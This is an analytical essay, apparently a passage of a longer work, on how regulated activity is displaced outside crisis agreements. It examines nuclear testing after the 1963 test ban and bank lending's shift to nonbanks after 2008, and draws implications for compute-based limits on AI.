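# How activity moves outside the scope of crisis agreements, and what that means for limits on AI

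## What does it mean for a regulated activity to be displaced?

After 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but continued testing them underground. After the financial crisis of 2008 banks became safer, and some lending moved to firms that are not banks.

A restricted activity is displaced when it moves into a form, place, stage or organisation that the rule does not cover. Both of these rules were crisis agreements, because governments concluded them, or pushed them to a conclusion, under the pressure of a recent emergency. Anyone who expects limits on artificial intelligence to arrive the same way, within months of an accident or scare, has reason to ask how much of the restricted activity continued in these cases and where it went.

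Almost every such rule relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the danger. Examiners can't recognise "dangerous lending" on sight, so instead of banning it, legislatures write rules for institutions that hold a banking licence. Equally dangerous lending by a firm without a licence then goes through an uncovered channel, meaning a way of carrying on the activity that the agreement leaves legal or unregulated.

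### Four routes

The simplest way to move an activity outside a regulation is to change its form. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) collected this and other precedents in *Red Teaming AI Policy* to predict how firms would respond to the EU's AI Act.

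Where the proxy is a quantity, people can stay just under it. Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, observe that a rule which starts at a certain size produces a cluster of activity just below that size. They still propose a size threshold for hedge funds. They expect most funds to shrink to escape supervision, and they accept this because a small fund can fail without wrecking a market, though they concede that this reasoning doesn't hold for many small funds that all behave alike. Clustering below a threshold is therefore a problem only if the activity is still dangerous at the smaller size.

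Officials also tend to apply a rule at one point in a process, so it doesn't constrain what happens at other points. Chrysler wanted its 2001 mini-cruiser to count as a passenger car at the border, because imported light trucks were taxed, and as a light truck afterwards, because the Environmental Protection Agency set looser standards for light trucks. According to Yew and colleagues, the company imported the vehicles with rear seats installed and then removed the seats.

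Last, someone else can carry out the regulated activity, or the same people can do it from somewhere else. Before 2007, commercial banks set up legally separate investment vehicles to hold assets that would have required more capital on the banks' own books. A company can also incorporate elsewhere, such as in Bermuda.

Criminologists use a similar list, which Guerette sets out in *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*. It distinguishes shifts of place, time, target, tactic and offence, and sometimes adds a change of offender. It omits the threshold route because crimes such as burglary are illegal at any scale. On AI, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts that firms will cut their formal exposure, shift functions across organisations or borders, pass risk to downstream users and switch to less visible practices. The paper treats all of these as rational adaptations to constraint,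 which seems right and means that firms can displace activity without acting in bad faith.

### Three things it is easy to confuse with displacement

Displacement happens within the rule, so the remedy, if there is one, is to change the rule. A state that secretly sets off a bomb in the atmosphere has broken the treaty, and a bank that falsifies its books has broken the law. The remedy for secret violations like these is inspection and punishment. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct in between, and count a case only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. The line is less clear than this definition suggests. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that scholars should stop describing such manoeuvres as "perfectly legal" and should ask whether the people making them reasonably believed they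 deserved the lighter treatment.

Growth that would have happened anyway is harder to separate from displacement, because the two look identical from the outside. Shadow banking, which is lending and similar finance by non-bank firms that escape most bank rules, grew fast after 2008. Partnoy cites an estimate by economists that the rising regulatory burden on banks accounts for more than half of its recent growth. The rest, which could be nearly half, has other causes, so it doesn't count as displacement.

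Negotiators create some exemptions knowingly. The AI Act exempts some open-source work and models built solely for scientific research, which its drafters said was to support innovation. A university laboratory that relies on the research exemption is doing what the legislators hoped for. Japan's whalers, who killed about 330 whales a year under a "scientific research" exemption, were presumably not using it as its negotiators had hoped. A move counts as displacement if the rule caused it. This excludes a developer that always published its models and now benefits from the open-source exemption, but includes one that reorganises its business to qualify. Because the exemption was deliberate, the second developer's move is not evidence that the drafters overlooked something.

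### Regulatory arbitrage and the boundary problem

Lawyers and economists each have a theory of why activity moves. The lawyers' theory is regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the legal form or location of an activity to get lighter rules while its substance stays much the same. In "Regulatory Arbitrage" (Texas Law Review, December 2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer argues that there are always gaps to exploit, because general laws have to define in advance how officials will treat a transaction, and no legal definition tracks the underlying economics exactly. His oldest example is from the Roman Empire, where small landowners under heavy taxation sold themselves into slavery, because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368.

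Fleischer finds an opening for arbitrage under any of three conditions:

- two regulatory regimes treat the same transaction differently;
- one regime treats two transactions with identical cash flows differently;
- the same transaction will get different treatment in the future from what it gets today.

The private equity firm Blackstone used a mismatch between tax and securities law when it went public in 2007. It kept down its costs under both by presenting its income as passive for tax purposes and itself as an active manager for securities purposes.

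Partnoy shows why regulatory arbitrage can persist when ordinary financial arbitrage does not. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, and their trading closes the price gap. But suppose a bank that holds a $100 share must also hold capital against it, at a cost of $1, while a derivative with the same economic effect has a capital cost of 50 cents. The share costs the bank $101 in total and the derivative $100.50. That 50-cent difference remains until somebody changes the rule, however many banks switch to the derivative.

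Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, described how the same pressure arises even without clever lawyers. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he observes that regulation which "actually bites" penalises the firms inside its boundary relative to those just outside, so business flows outwards. Brunnermeier and colleagues, including Goodhart, describe the steps. An effective rule lowers the return on capital in the regulated sector, and customers and investors find better terms elsewhere. As the regulated firms lose business, they open connected operations outside the boundary. In a panic the flow reverses, as depositors and creditors rush back to the protected firms and leave the unprotected ones to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

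Some displacement is a sign that a rule is working, because a rule that nobody tries to get round may not be restraining anyone. The objection that activity will move would, on its own, count against nearly all regulation, since any regulation short of total control leaves some activity outside its scope. Brunnermeier and colleagues deny that this makes regulation a waste of effort. They want the boundary drawn where few customers would find it easy to cross.

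Displacement is a broader term than arbitrage or the boundary problem. In arbitrage, the substance of an activity stays the same while its label changes. In the boundary problem, a borrower may switch to another lender without anyone restructuring anything. Displacement also covers cases where the substance changes. For example, a nuclear explosion deep underground is physically different from one in the open air and produces different fallout, even if weapon designers learn much the same from it.

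### How much moved, and how much harm it does

We need two numbers to judge whether a rule was worth having when activity moves outside its scope. The first is the displacement ratio, *d*, which is the rise in uncovered activity caused by the rule, divided by the fall in covered activity it caused. Climate researchers have long called this ratio carbon leakage, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The second number, *h*, is the harm done by a unit of displaced activity relative to a unit of covered activity.

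Count the harm of one covered unit as 1. A rule that cuts covered activity by *C* units removes *C* of harm. Of those units *dC* reappear elsewhere, each doing *h*, which puts back *dhC*. The change in total harm is therefore

*C*(*dh* − 1).

Suppose bank lending falls by 100 and 60 reappears at nonbanks, so that *d* = 0.6. If a nonbank loan is exactly as risky as a bank loan (*h* = 1), harm falls by 40. If it is twice as risky, harm rises by 20, and the rule has made matters worse while shrinking the total amount of lending. With *C* at 100, the change in harm for a few other values is:

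| | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.3 | −85 | −70 | −40 |
| *d* = 0.6 | −70 | −40 | +20 |
| *d* = 1 | −50 | 0 | +100 |

The rule breaks even when *h* equals 1/*d*. At *d* = 0.6, the displaced activity has to be about 1.67 times as harmful before the rule backfires.

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so *h* is 1 and a policy backfires only if leakage passes 100%. Some models produce figures that high, but the IPCC points to other studies that find them unlikely in real conditions. In finance, *h* may be above 1. Brunnermeier and colleagues warn that supervisors know less about the firms outside the boundary, and that those firms may manage their risks worse. Cetorelli and Kundu (2026) have evidence of something like this inside banking groups, where nonbank affiliates ran down their capital ratios after a regulatory shock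 and their credit quality got worse. Police researchers call displacement to something more harmful "malign", and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that it can overshadow whatever a measure achieved.

The value of *h* also depends on whose harm is counted. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, British regulators were relieved that foreign banks rather than British ones financed Canary Wharf, the big London office development. Guerette quotes a police officer with the same attitude: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care". That position may be defensible for a national regulator, but it is no use for an agreement about a danger that crosses borders.

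*d* will usually fall between 0 and 1, because moving costs money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) asks why companies do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage, given the rewards. Fleischer's answer lists several frictions: legal doctrines, the expense of an awkward structure, professional caution, ethics and politics. A firm restructures only when the regulatory saving exceeds the cost of restructuring. The ratio can also be negative. Criminologists have seen crime fall in areas next to those the police were targeting, an effect they call diffusion of benefits.

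The formula is crude because it makes harm proportional to volume, which is a poor description of a bank run, and leaves out any benefits of the activity. It is still better than arguing only from the fact that an activity moved.

The baseline is the hard part of measuring *d*, because both halves of the fraction refer to changes that the rule caused, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The CEESE's *Carbon leakage* page quotes an International Energy Agency definition that puts "as a result of" the policy into both halves, and IPBES's *leakage effect* entry likewise measures the reduction "relative to a baseline". In an invented example, bank lending falls from 1,000 to 950 after a new rule, while nonbank lending rises from 500 to 600. If neither would have changed without the rule, the rule cut bank lending by 50 and added 100 elsewhere, so *d* is 2, a very bad result.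 But if bank lending would have grown to 1,050 and nonbank lending to 540 without the rule, the same figures mean that it cut bank lending by 100 and added 60 elsewhere, so *d* is 0.6.

Economists usually estimate the baseline by comparing firms that a rule affected heavily with similar firms that it barely affected. This is possible in lending because there are thousands of firms to compare. When a treaty is between the only states with large nuclear arsenals, there are no similar states to compare them with, so any figure for *d* relies much more on judgement.

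### Some terms for AI

Computing power, or compute, is the usual proxy in limits on AI. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. A compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, governments would do better to base these rules directly on a model's capabilities and risks, but they often learn of these only after the developer has trained or even released the model.

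Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives it much of the other's ability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses both among the ways a training-compute figure can mislead. An open-weight model is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model within its own organisation without releasing it.

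## What happened to nuclear testing after the 1963 ban?

The campaign against nuclear testing began in response to radioactive fallout. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT) in the Marshall Islands. The fallout contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" on tests. By 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling was circulating a petition for a test ban, which 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

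The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a ban in Geneva in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The moratorium lasted until the late summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. On 30 October it set off Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb in history, with an estimated yield of 50 to 58 megatons. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Meanwhile, American doctors were documenting strontium-90, a by-product of the tests, in children's teeth.

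In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Over the next six months Norman Cousins, who led an American group that campaigned against testing, met President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and urged them to break the deadlock in the test-ban talks. Khrushchev invited American and British negotiators to Moscow, where talks began on 15 July 1963 and produced an initialled treaty on 25 July. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 14, and it came into force on 10 October. Negotiations had started and stopped for eight years before the Moscow talks. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes this to technical problems of verification and to changes in Cold War tensions.

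### Why underground tests stayed legal

The negotiators in Moscow first tried to ban all tests. They gave up, as their predecessors in Geneva had, because the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

Inspections mattered because underground tests are harder to identify from a distance than tests in the open air. An explosion in the open air throws out radioactive debris, which wind carries to places where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion that stays fully contained is cleaner but harder to police, because almost nothing escapes except a tremor. According to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, today's monitoring stations pick up many thousands of shockwaves a year, nearly all from earthquakes, and only radioactive particles or gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear. To settle a doubtful case, somebody has to inspect the site.

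Seismology has improved a great deal since, but the problem remains. In August 1997 instruments recorded a tremor near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya, and initial reports suggested a nuclear test. The US government later concluded that the event had occurred 130 km away, under the Arctic Ocean, and was probably an earthquake.

A full ban faced obstacles besides verification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), which the heads of the American armed services sent to the defense secretary the day after the Moscow talks opened, restated that they would find a full ban incompatible with national security if it neither allowed tests too small for instruments to detect nor provided adequate inspection on the ground. The Chiefs may have been worried about cheating, since a ban that nobody can verify binds only the honest side, but they may also have wanted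 to go on testing. American weapons scientists had opposed a ban since at least 1957, so both motives were probably at work, and Washington might have rejected a full ban even with a perfect seismometer.

The exemption for underground tests was proposed well before the Moscow talks. According to a history from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on only atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959, as a first step. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except small underground explosions. The underground exemption was therefore three and a half years old when the Cuban crisis made a treaty urgent, which is evidence against the theory that haste created it.

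### What the treaty prohibits

Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if their "radioactive debris" crosses the borders of the country that carried them out. The proxy is therefore where the bomb goes off and where its debris comes down. The treaty doesn't limit the number of tests, their size or what the designers learn from them.

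The 1963 treaty was openly a partial ban. Its preamble sets out the aim of ending all test explosions "for all time", and Article I says that the clause on radioactive debris does not prejudge a later treaty that would also ban underground tests.

The treaty did close two routes around the ban that might otherwise have been easy. The words "any other nuclear explosion" prevent a state from relabelling a weapons test as civil engineering. This was a real possibility, because the United States was then exploring peaceful uses of nuclear explosives, and the two kinds of explosion are technically indistinguishable, as NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* points out. The second paragraph of Article I forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in a banned test anywhere, so they could not arrange for a non-member to test for them.

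American officials later disagreed about how far that second prohibition reached. The Pentagon wanted to monitor French atmospheric tests, partly to gather data on weapons effects that the United States could no longer collect itself. State Department officials objected that this amounted to "participation". Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, overruled them, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

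The debris clause favours large countries, because fallout that lands inside Nevada or Kazakhstan doesn't breach it, however much it harms the people living there. The treaty also created no international body to check compliance, so each party relies on its own instruments.

### The number of tests

The standard count is *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. It gives only annual totals, without splitting 1963 at 5 August, so that year has its own columns below. The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which runs to the present. "Air" includes a few underwater tests.

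| | Air, to 1962 | Underground, to 1962 | Air, 1963 | Underground, 1963 | Air, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 213 | 89 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
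| Total | 457 | 95 | 4 | 46 | 69 | 1,387 |

Over the whole period, the United States exploded 217 devices in the air and 815 underground, and the Soviet Union exploded 219 in the air and 496 underground. The 217 includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which is why some other tallies give 215. From 1962, Britain tested jointly with the Americans in Nevada, and SIPRI lists those tests as British.

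The three original parties stopped testing in the air completely. Worldwide, 17% of tests up to 1962 were underground, compared with 95% from 1964 onward.

### How much of this was displacement?

The treaty may have displaced less testing than the jump from 17% to 95% suggests, because the American programme was already moving underground.

A crude estimate of the displacement ratio *d* comes from comparing the six years before the treaty year with the six years after it. The earlier period, 1957–62, includes both the moratorium and the bursts of testing before and after it.

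| Tests per year | Air, 1957–62 | Underground, 1957–62 | Underground, 1964–69 | Crude *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.3 | 14.5 | 45.8 | 1.5 |
| Soviet Union | 31.0 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All three | 54.3 | 15.2 | 62.0 | 0.9 |

If the figures are taken at face value, nine underground tests replaced every ten tests that the treaty stopped, and the United States added more tests underground than it gave up.

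The American figure is hard to believe given the annual counts. The United States conducted 5 underground tests in 1957, 15 in 1958, none during the moratorium, 10 in 1961 and 57 in 1962. All its tests in 1961 were underground, two years before any treaty required it. After the treaty, the yearly count ranged from 38 to 56 for the rest of the decade, and it never again reached the 1962 level. If the programme would have continued at that level anyway, the treaty added no American underground tests, and the American *d* is about zero.

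However, 1962 may have been a catch-up year after a three-year halt in testing, in which case the number of tests would have dropped without the treaty. There is also direct evidence that the treaty helped to keep the number up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated August 1963, supports ratification only if the government adopts four safeguards. The first is "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs". The others are well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better detection of other countries' tests. The military thus made its support partly conditional on testing that the treaty still allowed. The American *d* therefore lies between 0 and 1.5. The lower part of that range seems likelier, because a programme that the treaty had greatly enlarged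 ought to have passed its earlier peak at some point.

The Soviet case is easier to interpret because the Soviet Union had exploded only two devices underground before 1963, so no earlier trend could explain the rise that followed. It exploded 9 in 1964, 14 in 1965 and 18 in 1966, and by the late 1970s it had reached 31 a year. Nearly all of this rise looks like displacement. The amount of atmospheric testing the treaty prevented is uncertain, because the Soviet totals of 58 in 1961 and 78 in 1962 were exceptional. If the normal pace was closer to the 25 a year of 1957–58, then *d* was about 0.6 instead of 0.5.

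Setting the United States figure to zero and leaving the others unchanged lowers the combined ratio from 0.9 to about 0.3. That range is wide for one of the best-documented cases, and almost all of it comes from one assumption about what the United States would have done without the ban.

Counting tests also treats a small explosion and a huge one as equal. SIPRI's table doesn't list yields, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio by explosive force, but that ratio would surely be lower than the ratio by count. At 58 megatons, Tsar Bomba released as much energy as nearly 390 explosions of 150 kilotons, the limit the superpowers later agreed for underground tests. The Joint Chiefs expected the treaty to shut the United States out of the highest yields and preserve the Soviet lead there. They also expected both sides to lose some knowledge of weapons effects that only tests in the banned environments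 could provide. They thought the Soviet Union could catch up in low-yield battlefield weapons by testing underground, though at great expense. So the testing that moved underground was mostly for developing smaller warheads, and much of the very large testing ended.

### What improved and what did not

Atmospheric explosions worldwide, including those of France and China, fell 93%, from 330 in 1957–62 to 23 in 1964–69. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* credits the move underground with reducing the world's exposure to fallout towards natural levels. People living downwind of test sites also received less fallout immediately after a test, but they were still exposed to some. Ploughshares funds disarmament work and has a stake in the treaty's reputation, but this claim is not very controversial, because a fully contained underground test emits negligible fallout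 compared with one in the air.

Many underground explosions vented radioactive gas and debris to the surface and contaminated the soil. In Kazakhstan, lasting anger over the health effects of Soviet testing forced the Semipalatinsk site to close in 1991, 28 years after the treaty.

Warhead development hardly slowed after the 1963 treaty. The United States developed and tested a neutron bomb in the 1970s, and the world's stockpile grew from about 37,000 weapons in 1965 to 47,000 in 1975 and over 60,000 in the late 1980s. This growth is weak evidence about testing, because most of it came from production, which the treaty didn't limit, but it does show that the treaty didn't greatly hinder the arms race.

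How much good the treaty did depends on which harm we measure. For fallout, *h*, the relative harm of a displaced test, is small. If *h* was 0.05 (an invented figure) and *d*, the share of stopped tests that moved underground, was 0.9, then stopping 100 atmospheric tests cut fallout by the equivalent of about 96. For progress in weapons design, *h* is much closer to 1, since a designer can learn most of what he needs from an underground test. If *h* was 1, stopping 100 atmospheric tests cut this progress by the equivalent of only 10 tests if *d* was 0.9, or 70 if it was 0.3. The treaty therefore worked as a public health measure on any plausible assumption, but it may have achieved very little as arms control.

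### Countries that did not sign

France and China did not join the treaty, and together they carried out 69 atmospheric tests from 1964 onwards. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty came into force. The treaty's failure to cover these tests was a serious gap, but the tests were not displacement, because both countries were building their own arsenals for their own reasons and neither was testing on behalf of a signatory.

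France tested underground in Algeria from 1961 to 1966, then moved to the South Pacific and tested in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice and sent naval vessels to the test area, and Greenpeace sailed into it. In 1974 France announced that its future tests would be underground. It had averaged about five atmospheric tests a year from 1966 to 1974, and it averaged almost nine underground tests a year over the next nine years. If the move underground caused the whole increase, *d* was about 1.7, but a growing French programme might have tested more often anyway. France still hadn't joined the treaty, so diplomatic and public pressure had displaced its testing without a binding rule.

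China's last atmospheric test was in 1980, and no government has acknowledged one since. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested underground from the start, even though North Korea never signed the 1963 treaty. Independent experts suspect that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979, known as the "Vela incident", was an Israeli atmospheric test carried out with South African help, but no government has officially confirmed this and it isn't counted in the tallies.

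### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes, so that neither side could carry out a larger test by calling it peaceful. India had described its first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, as peaceful. It took place underground, where the 1963 treaty allowed both weapons tests and peaceful explosions.

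Testing remained frequent after the 1974 threshold agreement. American and Soviet underground tests together averaged 56 a year in 1964–73 and 42 a year in 1975–84. The decline was entirely American and had begun by 1971, three years before the agreement. The Soviet average rose from 17 to 24 between the two periods.

Verification was again a problem, because enforcing a limit of 150 kilotons required each side to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from seismic signals. The treaty remained stalled in the US Senate through the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Both agreements came into force on 11 December 1990, after negotiators added a stronger verification protocol. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier.

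### The comprehensive ban

Carter's negotiators made real progress towards a full ban between 1977 and 1980, but the Pentagon, the Energy Department and members of Congress opposed it, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances. Reagan shelved the effort in 1982. In 1988, several non-aligned countries asked for a conference to amend the 1963 treaty so that it also banned underground tests. A third of the treaty's parties can call such a conference, but an amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. The conference met in January 1991 and failed to adopt the amendment because it lacked that consent.

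Testing stopped before a treaty required it to. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992, shortly before President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a moratorium that Congress had passed. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994.

Several proposals in those years would have left some nuclear explosions outside the treaty. In 1993 Clinton administration officials drafted a plan for a treaty permitting explosions of up to one kiloton, and in 1995 the Pentagon backed a limit of 500 tons. American negotiators at one stage wanted the treaty to last only ten years, and China insisted until mid-1996 on an exemption for peaceful explosions. All of these proposals failed. The Arms Control Association, which was one of the campaigners against testing, gives campaigners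 much of the credit, but a report by former weapons scientists in August 1995 also disputed the need for small tests. Clinton endorsed a zero-yield ban three days later.

The UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction remain permitted, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to begin at that point. These "subcritical" experiments are partly why activity has picked up again at the old test sites.

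Thirty years later the CTBT is still not in force. It can take effect only when all 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it. This condition stops the treaty from binding some nuclear powers while others stay outside, as France and China did in 1963, but it also lets any one of the 44 block it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

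Even so, countries have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. Since the treaty opened for signature, there have been ten acknowledged tests: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea, the last in September 2017. From 1955 to 1989, the average was 55 a year. A monitoring network designed for 337 facilities is about 90% complete and already sends data to Vienna. On-site inspections, which negotiators could not agree on in 1963, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

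### The dispute in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His energy secretary soon denied that there were plans to resume nuclear testing, and eleven months later the United States had not resumed it. Early in 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a very low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. They have also accused Russia of low-yield testing. Both countries deny the accusations, according to the Associated Press' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

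Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes the seismic data on the 2020 event as inconclusive and adds that the monitoring system could miss very small explosions altogether (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). If China did carry out such a test, it acted against a treaty it has signed, so this would be secret cheating rather than displacement. But the accusation concerns the smallest explosions, which instruments have always had the most trouble identifying.

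The United States and China have started to discuss inspections without waiting for the treaty. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of confidential talks, and *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes an American push for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026).

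Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), although Russia's own ratification is now also missing. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that his country was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

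## How much bank risk moved to shadow banking after 2008?

Bank lending provides better evidence about displacement than nuclear testing does, because the rules introduced after the 2008 crisis constrained some banks more than others.

Nonbank finance has grown since 2008. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the major economies, tracks 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90% of world GDP. Nonbanks there held $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of all financial assets (FSB, 2025). Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, against 4.7% for banks. *Banking on Nonbanks*, an IMF working paper (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026), puts the nonbank share in 2008 at 43%.

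Much of this total has little to do with bank lending. It includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, and it grows when share prices rise, which was one reason for the 2024 increase. The FSB therefore also tracks a "narrow measure", which covers only activities with weaknesses like a bank's, such as short-term funding that investors may withdraw in a panic.

The shift is easier to see in American lending to companies. In her speech *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025. She saw "no mystery" about the cause and blamed post-crisis rules that she thought had become excessive relative to the risk. She was defending a proposal to relax those rules, and the research supports only part of her claim.

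### The rules

The Basel Committee, where national bank regulators agree on common standards, endorsed Basel III in September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Basel III raised minimum capital for all banks, but it has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. American regulators proposed their version in June 2012, published the final rules in July 2013 and phased in the tighter requirements from 2015.

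Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and large American banking groups have faced mandatory stress tests since 2012. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance against lending to companies that already had very heavy debts. Seru (2019) says in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* that the guidance kept JPMorgan and Bank of America out of the riskiest deals and let nonbanks take their place. Regulators have reversed several parts of it since 2017.

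### What a capital requirement costs on one loan

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is its capital. When a borrower defaults, the owners take the loss first, and depositors lose nothing until the capital runs out. A capital requirement sets the bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its "risk-weighted" assets. American rules give an ordinary corporate loan a weight of 100%, so it counts in full.

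Owners expect a higher return than depositors because they bear more risk. Suppose a company wants to borrow $1 million for a year. A bank's shareholders expect 12% and its depositors 3%, and regulators raise its capital requirement from 6% to 10%. A nonbank has no capital requirement and chooses to fund 5% of the loan with owners' money, but it has no insured deposits, so it pays 3.3% to borrow. These figures are invented and leave out defaults, staff and taxes.

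| | Bank at 6% | Bank at 10% | Nonbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Borrowed money | $940,000 | $900,000 | $950,000 |
| Yearly cost of owners' money | $7,200 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Yearly cost of borrowed money | $28,200 | $27,000 | $31,350 |
| Total yearly cost | $35,400 | $39,000 | $37,350 |
| Lowest rate without a loss | 3.54% | 3.90% | 3.74% |

The higher requirement replaces $40,000 of deposits with $40,000 of capital, which costs nine percentage points more, so the bank's costs rise by $3,600 a year. Before the change, the bank could offer the loan at 3.6%, which the nonbank couldn't match. Afterwards, the nonbank can offer 3.8%, and the bank would lose money at that rate.

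The real cost is probably smaller, because a bank with more capital is safer and its shareholders should accept a lower return. But small differences matter when lenders compete for the same borrower. The proposal Bowman was defending would cut the weight from 100% to 65% for companies the bank considers investment grade. In the example, the bank would then need only $65,000 of capital, its costs would fall to $35,850, and it would underbid the nonbank again.

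Some nonbanks don't compete on price. Private credit funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and lend it directly to companies. In the United States, this market has grown to $1.4 trillion, about 10% of corporate borrowing. According to Bowman, business development companies, a type of fund that is sometimes open to ordinary savers, make most of their loans at four percentage points or more above the benchmark rate, while large banks make most of theirs at two points or less. These funds mostly serve smaller and riskier borrowers, or borrowers who will pay for speed and flexible terms. Some of those borrowers would not have got a bank loan even under the old rules.

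### Loans to companies

Large companies often take out syndicated loans, which several lenders fund together and can later sell in pieces. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) studied these loans in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, using a confidential register that American regulators keep. The register covers loans above $20 million and records who held each piece at the end of each year, so the economists could follow a piece from a bank to its buyer.

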